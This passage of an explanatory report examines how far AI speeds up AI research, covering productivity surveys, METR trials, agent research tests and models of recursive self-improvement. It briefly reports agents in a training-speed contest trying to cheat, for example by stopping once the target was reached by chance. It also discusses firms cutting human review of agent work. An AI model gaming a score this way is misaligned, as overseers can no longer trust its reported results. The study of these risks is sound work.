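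| Hours worked by employee-directed agents (August 2026) | 6 | Hours worked by the employees |
| Staff's estimate of their output (March 2026) | About 4 | Working without AI |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 | Before October 2025 |

Some of the gap must come from the estimates themselves. The March figure is the median answer from 130 research staff. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research by METR showed that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

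OpenAI asked a better question. It had 101 research staff say what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. Suppose a team of ten would be equally happy with six people and agents, or ten people and no agents. Each of the six must then be getting as much done as

$$\frac{10}{6} \approx 1.7$$

people without agents. This is a long way below 12. It is also a hypothetical question put to people at a different company, and some of them may have been thinking of colleagues they would miss. But people probably think harder about losing four colleagues than about picking a number in a poll.

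Even a real 12-fold gain would shrink on the way to a finished model. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half of the work goes 12 times faster, the whole goes only 1.85 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast. The researcher with the invoices might have her code in ten minutes instead of two hours, but she would still wait just as long for the two small models to train.

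Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, people couldn't review it fast enough, and the company now calls human review a bottleneck. Its agents also spend around 80% of each session waiting for someone to answer a question or approve a step, according to Business Today. If the figure of six agent hours per human hour includes that waiting, the agents worked only about 1.2 hours for each human hour. Setting up, directing and supervising AI also grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

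Extra work also tends to be less valuable than the work people were already doing. A researcher with time for one experiment runs the one she thinks most promising. If AI gives her time for 12, the other 11 are ones she thought less promising, so running all 12 probably won't teach her 12 times as much. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

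However, the 1.9 figure may understate how much faster the research itself has become. New models improve partly because companies use more compute to train them, and partly because researchers find better methods. If each accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and compute still contributes 0.5, as METR's finding suggests, then better methods must now contribute 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true split, but if compute contributed anything and its contribution hasn't changed, progress from methods must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9.

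The 1.9 figure also covers a longer period than the 12-fold estimate. Staff gave that estimate for the best internal model in October 2026, and a few months earlier they had estimated about half as much for Mythos 5. They had weaker tools for most of the year that the 1.9 covers. Some of their work with the October model will also affect only models that Anthropic hasn't yet trained. If their estimates are even roughly proportional to the real gains, Anthropic's models should improve even faster in 2027, unless training runs and human review hold them back more than they do now.

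## What do outside tests of AI doing AI research show?

Anthropic's staff estimate their own gain from AI at about 12 times, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, so researchers outside the AI companies have tried to measure the effect. Some measure how long programmers take with and without AI, or how much they produce, while others give AI agents a research problem and check the results. Agents do well when a computer can score each attempt quickly, but much worse when the task requires deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing.

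### Are programmers faster with AI?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, which Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects, whose code is public. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a computer randomly decided whether they could use AI.

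The programmers took 19% longer on average when they used AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the tools were from early 2025 and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main one before. The error in the programmers' own estimates is still relevant, since most figures for AI's effect on researchers come from asking the researchers. In a METR survey about work done around March 2026, respondents reported gains of around twofold, which METR (2026) treats with great caution. When METR published the survey, it noted that people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities.

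In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of whom had also been in the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. The returning programmers took 18% less time with it and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. For the returning programmers, the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR doesn't trust these results, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Programmers who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

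To see how much this could matter, suppose that the new programmers kept back a fifth of their work (measured by the time it takes without AI), and that AI would have halved the time for those jobs. The saving on all their work would then be

$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 50\% \approx 13\%,$$

about three times what METR measured. The numbers for the missing jobs are invented, but METR also thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimate. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which each programmer either uses AI for everything or not at all.

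### More code, but less than that in finished software

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, avoided the problem of reluctant volunteers by studying the records of one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* each engineer merged within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check before it joins the shared code. The records cover 802 developers and nearly 200,000 pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

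AI didn't necessarily cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as much after starting to use AI. Two stricter methods gave estimated gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods miss gains that build up with practice. They also think the firm was an unusually favourable place to use AI because it didn't limit developers' spending on the tools. Spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

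The gain was about 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This may help explain the result of METR's first trial, in which people worked on mature projects averaging over a million lines of code.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The firm didn't undo a larger share of its changes, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet.

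People may be reviewing AI research code less often when it was written with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 public code projects from AI developers, where 17% of recent pull requests contain traces of AI use. People reviewed a somewhat smaller share of these than of other pull requests, but the difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor.

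Automated tests are not a substitute for human review. METR found that software project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass a programming benchmark's tests. A change that works can still be hard to maintain, for example because it duplicates code elsewhere in the project.

The gains are even smaller when measured by released software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools they studied, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, programmers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but released only 1.3 times as much software.

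The last figure isn't quite a fair measure of the newest tools. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers didn't calculate how autonomous agents affected releases, because agents can't release software directly. Excluding agents, saved changes increased by 140%, still far more than the 30% increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. In a single stage where code $A$ and human effort $H$ matter equally, output would be

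$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If code and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays there, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. This limit holds as long as people have to do the other half of the work, so it would disappear if AI could also do the testing and final checks.

Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in total app use. The lack of growth in use matters less for AI research, because a company doesn't need to attract customers for its internal training code.

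### Research that a computer can score

Several tests give agents a small piece of actual AI research. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed amount of time to train a small language model to answer questions better, and a program then scores the trained model. The agent can try an idea, look at the score and try again. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that, according to a note beside GPT-5.5's results, people had to tell the agent to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

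The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because skilled people have already spent years on it. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than 2. Some of their ideas have been useful outside the contest, such as Muon, a new training method that was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

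METR first estimated how much human work it takes to cut training time by 1%. Two leading contributors described how long six of their records had taken, which came to about 14 hours per 1% cut. METR rounded its overall estimate to 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then started six AI models from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 each for running the model and for chips for experiments.

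The agents' apparent progress was often random variation in the timings. When METR timed their programs again, those by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no improvement, while GPT-5.5's had improved by about 1% and Opus 4.8's by about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would have improved the programs by about 4% for $10,000.

METR summarises this with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The agent would achieve more than a person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Running the agent twice wouldn't double the improvement. METR compares the work to picking apples, where an agent that can reach only the low branches soon runs out of fruit.

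These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs, which is probably too low. METR didn't count the roughly 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about the contest in general. Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 if 1% costs $10,000 of human work, and falls to $120 if it costs $1,000. METR's set-up also wasted money on experiments, though METR doubts that a better set-up would have raised the agents' maximum gain.

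The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to use. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the agent found by studying which parts of the program took the most time. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Some of the changes were attempts to cheat, such as stopping as soon as the model happened to reach the target.

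However, adjusting settings can still produce large gains. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how original the idea was. Together they made training 31 times faster, and the shallow and moderately original ideas alone made it about 21 times faster. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four contained a deep idea, but METR notes that four randomly chosen human records from the same period might not have either. One agent found that the program had not been applying one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

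AI has done better in other tests of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Prime Intellect that its agents beat a human baseline on the same contest in a large automated search. As described earlier, Anthropic's agents also far outscored two human researchers on a problem about supervising stronger models. Both results come from companies with an interest in promoting their AI, and people chose the problems and how to score them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. METR also tested agents working alone, whereas researchers normally work alongside agents.

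### Research that needs a judge

The best-known attempt to automate a whole research project is the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana described in the journal Nature in March 2026. It generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Sakana entered three of the system's papers for blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept.

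That is a fair description, because workshops are side events that usually accept weaker and more preliminary work than the main conference does. Reviewers are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Suppose a mediocre paper has a 30% chance of getting into a workshop. Someone who submits three has a

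$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

chance of getting at least one accepted. A system called Zochi, from the company Intology, later had a paper accepted at a main conference, according to Intology, but people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

To get better judges, Kirgis and colleagues found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, additional money for chips, and internet access, but couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. Researchers from both groups, who had spent months on the same questions,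 then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of Kirgis's eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

But both papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like ones the authors had once had, and then dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

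Both agents had tools that reviewed their drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later complained about. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting over, although they had plenty of time and more than half of their $3,000 left. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent made the opposite mistake, spending its whole budget in just over two days. Its paper had much the same weaknesses.

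Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents they tested gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But in the speedrun, where the only goal was a better score, agents sometimes tried to cheat.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. It is also unclear how well a good human researcher would have done in six days, since the original authors took much longer. Still, a human researcher whose paper had just been rejected would probably have used the remaining time and money to fix it.

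Research inside a company may depend less on this sort of originality. An engineer who wants a model to train 1% faster has a clear target, as in the speedrun. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development consists of such work. If most of it does, agents could speed up progress a great deal without writing good papers.

### Could AI learn to judge research?

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Full automation is a high bar, because one step that AI can't do is enough to rule it out. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, a newer model, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In November, METR's staff found no use for any of the tests that AI models had designed for them.

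AI may still be able to learn judgement despite these results. Models were bad at programming until companies trained them on huge numbers of problems with automatic scores, and perhaps similar training can teach them to choose research projects. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can already beat experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. AI companies also have detailed records of their own experiments, including the failures, which rarely appear in published papers. The speedrun contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

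Newer models may also explore better without any such training. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Learning from research is slower than learning from a game, though. A speedrun program shows in about two minutes whether a change worked. A researcher who picks a new way to train a large model may wait months to find out whether it works, and even then she won't know how well the projects she turned down would have gone. A company can run small, quick experiments instead, but it takes judgement to know which results will hold up in a large model.

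Another possibility is to train models on the verdicts of AI reviewers, which are quick and cheap. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, all of the drafts were bad, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every one. It seems to have judged research better than the agents did, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, and training a model on that reviewer's verdicts would teach it nothing. Testing the agents' reviewer on some good papers as well would show whether it can tell good from bad.

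## When would AI-driven research start to feed on itself?

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines. He wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that would leave people far behind.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement to AI may be harder to find than the last. If a new model is twice as good at research but the remaining problems are three times as hard, progress will slow even if AI does all the work.

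AI helps research whenever people get more done with it than without it. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades. The feedback strengthens if each new model helps more than the one before. But *self-sustaining acceleration* requires AI progress to keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Suppose Anthropic stopped hiring people and buying chips today. If its models still improved faster next year than this year, and faster again the year after, the acceleration would be self-sustaining.

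METR tentatively attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. The feedback has probably strengthened, since staff report larger gains with newer models. But Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, and nobody knows whether progress would have sped up without that growth.

### One phrase, several meanings

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for all of these things. METR notes that Musk, Karpathy and others apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI, while some people reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the phrase even more loosely, including systems that merely revise their own answers.

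*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes two versions of the idea from Anthropic's Jack Clark. In the "maximalist" version, AI designs its own successor without help, while in the "prosaic" one, AI companies' productivity rises at a compounding rate. Clark's forecast of a 60% chance by the end of 2028, in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), is about the maximalist version.

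An AI could meet Clark's maximalist definition without speeding anything up. Cotra distinguishes "adequacy", when machines can just barely do a job without people, from "supremacy", when people would only slow them down. An AI that took ten years to build its successor would have reached adequacy, but a company would do better to keep its staff. Acceleration could also become self-sustaining while people still did some of the research.

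### The standard model

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into better technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is software quality. Measured by efficiency, it doubles when reaching a given level of ability takes half as much compute. $dA/dt$ is how fast $A$ is rising, and $E$ is the amount of research labour, whether from people or AI.

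The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. To see its effect, we can divide both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

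If $\beta$ is 1, every doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or $E = kA$, where $k$ is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

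$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The returns to research effort are the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$. As $A$ rises, the growth rate rises if $r$ is above 1, because the growing workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty of the problems. The growth rate stays constant if $r$ is 1 and falls if $r$ is below 1.

Better software can also make each AI researcher smarter instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then grows in the same proportion. They concede this is questionable, since nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as smart gets as much done as two ordinary ones.

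### How the loop speeds up or fades

Averaging published estimates for three fields of AI, Chan and colleagues get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.4. Every doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39} \approx 1.31$, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the time in which software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. If we round this up to nine, the time needed is

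$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would by then take about five weeks.

If we lower $\lambda$ to 0.62 and change nothing else, $r$ falls to about 0.6 and the loop fades, with each doubling taking 31% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if λ = 1.40 | Months if λ = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
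| Second | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Third | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 39.1 |
| All nine together | 17 | 151 |

If software kept improving at today's pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months. In the fading case, they would take twelve and a half years. Software would still become about 500 times better, but it would improve more slowly every year, even with AI doing all of the research.

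The accelerating case can't continue for long. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months, two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ must eventually drop below 1 because of physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. A tenfold speed-up requires software to become about 370 times better. This is plausible, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms have made training a model to GPT-2's level 700 times faster since 2019.

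### How well does anyone know r?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give central estimates of $r$ from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. If $\beta$ stays at 1.01, progress becomes ten times faster after about 31 months when $r$ is 1.2 and about 9 months when $r$ is 1.9.

The 90% intervals are much wider. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so acceleration looks likely. The intervals for the other two fields include values below 1, and one goes down to 0.38, where the loop would fade even faster than in the table.

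Ho and Whitfill had no direct measure of research labour, so they counted published papers in each field, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors. Both counts miss engineers who never publish and ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, use shortcuts between network layers that were inspired by work in computer vision. If the missing labour grew faster or slower than the labour they counted, the estimate of $r$ is wrong.

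Another problem is that compute grew rapidly over the same period. Researchers may have found better methods partly because they had more chips to test them on. Some methods also work well only in large models. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones with a little. Some of the progress the estimates attribute to researchers may therefore have depended on extra chips. If so, $r$ would be lower in a loop with a fixed stock of chips.

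Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this with figures from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field roughly tripled. They guessed that compute makes up two thirds of the research input and labour one third. Using natural logarithms of the growth factors, this gives

$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.85} \approx 0.96,$$

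which is already slightly below 1. It also assumes that labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, $r$ shrinks to a third of that, about 0.3. The same cut reduces the estimates from paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6, so none of them would produce an explosion. But the size of the cut depends on the guess that compute matters in proportion to its share of spending.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress $2^{1.4} \approx 2.6$ times as fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that doubling the inputs to research may not even double progress. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first.

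When progress is steady, we can estimate the ratio $r$ from the data much better than we can estimate $\lambda$ alone. If we keep $r$ at 1.39 but set $\lambda$ to 1, a tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it takes 44 months. So even if we knew $r$ exactly, we couldn't say how quickly the loop would accelerate.

Other errors could mean that the true $r$ is higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's first stage of training, and one brilliant researcher may find things that any number of mediocre ones would miss. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast the automation of AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to rule out in advance. That seems right, given how much these estimates of $r$ can change.

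### How many AI researchers could a company run?

Chan and colleagues also estimate the size of the workforce that would do the research. AI models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI has enough compute to generate roughly $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models generated an average of about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run

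$$\frac{10^{13}}{5\times 10^{5}} = 2\times 10^{7}$$

researchers, or 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

This assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. OpenAI's own use of agents is a reason to doubt this. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses a price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-5. At that price, a working day of 500,000 tokens costs $5. But OpenAI's autumn figures were 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day and, for the median researcher, about $2,400 a day at list prices. If both figures describe the same typical researcher, an agent's working day costs about $420, or 84 times the $5 estimate.

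Dividing the 20 million by 84 gives about 240,000. This is a rough check, because list prices include a profit and cover the text that agents read as well as what they write. But OpenAI's agents still need human help with many tasks, and an expert-level system might cost more.

Epoch AI developed the method in October 2025. Its median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gave only about 100,000. All of these estimates use the company's entire capacity for running models, so running that many AI researchers would leave no capacity for customers.

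Running costs might fall quickly, though. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, an 84-fold difference would disappear in less than two years. Even 240,000 researchers would be far more than any frontier company employs.

Putting the 20 million straight into the equation would be a mistake. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 million AI researchers multiplies $E$ by 10,000, which with $\lambda$ at 1.40 would make progress about 400,000 times faster overnight. Chan and colleagues avoid this absurd result by starting from today's pace. Ho and Whitfill note that even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

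### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a model of full automation can't show how strong the feedback is now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists give a condition that also applies while people and AI work together. They divide the loop into three links, and acceleration sustains itself if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{AI's effect on research} \times \text{software's effect on AI} > 1.$$

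The return to research is how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors set it at 1, because efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measure software's effect on AI in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with models gaining around 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

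AI's effect on research is the least certain link. With the other two set at 1 and 6.5, it must be more than $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

There is no direct measurement of this, so Cunningham and his co-authors make a rough estimate from a longer period. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's research staff have reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is

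$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or 9% per point. The three links multiply to about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

The true figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies only to labour, and research needs compute too. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies the total by only $4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$, or 3% per point.

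But published estimates of software efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and using the highest would reverse the main result. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and AI has to add only about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration to have already begun, though the 3% estimate would still be too low.

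A second method starts with how companies spend their research money. Cunningham and his co-authors cite work suggesting that a model one point better is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. To find the effect on all research, we multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Even at 30%, that share would have to be at least half for the overall effect to reach 15%.

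AI companies don't publish that share. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It must have started at 1% or less, but we can't tell from this how close it now is to half.

AI's effect on research is probably growing as well. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since February 2025 understates how much each point helps today. In October, Anthropic's staff rated their best internal model about twice as helpful as Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled, and the new model scored no more than about 4.5 points higher, Anthropic would have met the condition. The staff ratings come from informal polls, so they don't show that Anthropic has met it, but they are a reason to measure the effect properly.

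Cunningham and co-author Whitfill, writing for METR, call their numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also write that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but their source is Cunningham's paper, not a separate measurement.

Even if a company crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be only a "growth spurt". Suppose AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the training compute. By Amdahl's law, the total compute needed could then never fall by more than half. A few quarters of faster progress therefore wouldn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself.

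### Software and hardware together

The discussion so far assumes that chips stay the same, but AI can also help design better ones. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model several fields of research that speed one another up. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware, it could in principle set off an intelligence explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

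We can see why two loops are stronger than one by simplifying the problem. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and the amount of research labour depends on software quality multiplied by hardware quality. In steady growth, software quality grows $r_S$ times as fast as research labour, and hardware quality $r_H$ times as fast. Since labour is the product of the two, its own growth rate is the sum of theirs. The loop therefore accelerates if

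$$r_S + r_H > 1.$$

If, for illustration, $r_S = 0.6$ and $r_H = 0.5$, each loop would fade on its own, but together they would accelerate because the two values sum to 1.1. The low estimates of $r$ for software therefore don't rule out an explosion.

Davidson and his co-authors also include a financial feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips help produce better AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this is clearly happening already inside individual AI companies. This loop makes acceleration easier to achieve because AI progress increases compute instead of leaving it fixed.

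The three papers have overlapping authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent papers would be. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote Chan's paper, and Halperin co-wrote Cunningham's. The result on combined loops gives mathematical conditions under which quantities such as research labour would grow to infinity in a finite time, but it doesn't show that the real economy meets them.

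The combined loop would also be slower. A company can use a better training method almost immediately, but it usually takes years to manufacture chips with a better design and finish the data centres that will house them.

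## What could hold the loop back?

A company that can run millions of AI researchers might still struggle to improve its models much faster. People may have to approve the plans, experiments need chips, and training a large model takes months. The company may also decide that going faster is too dangerous.

### Work that only people can do

Suppose that improving a model takes 100 days of work, one step after another, and that AI can do 80 days' worth of it ten times as fast as people. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with AI's share of the work, $p$, at 80%. Even if AI did its share instantly, the 20 days of human work would remain, so the project could never go more than 5 times faster. Human work would also fill 20 of the 28 days, so any large further gain would have to come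 from shortening it.

The usual reply is that $p$ keeps rising. Each time AI learns to do half of the remaining work, the ceiling doubles. For example, it goes from 5 to 10 when $p$ goes from 80% to 90%. Progress could therefore keep speeding up if AI keeps halving the remaining work at regular intervals and also gets faster at its own part. AI's own speed matters because an AI that did everything at ten times human speed would make the project only ten times faster. This fits the finding by Davidson and his co-authors that fast enough automation could set off an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

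Nobody knows how quickly the remaining human tasks will shrink. Chan and colleagues say there is no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow down the rest. In August, Anthropic found no area of its AI R&D that Claude had fully taken over. The last tasks may also be the hardest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives AI's "lack of taste" as a reason why research might still need people. Kirgis and colleagues found this problem in the agents they tested.

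Some of the human work is optional, though. An AI company could raise $p$ by cutting back on human review, as the software company studied by He and colleagues did, and by letting agents change code or launch training runs without approval. The company would gain from this only if the agents' mistakes set it back less than waiting for people did.

AI could also run out of improvements to make in the work it does well. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI will probably help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently. It will probably help less with new model designs, which take many resources to check.

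### Chips for experiments

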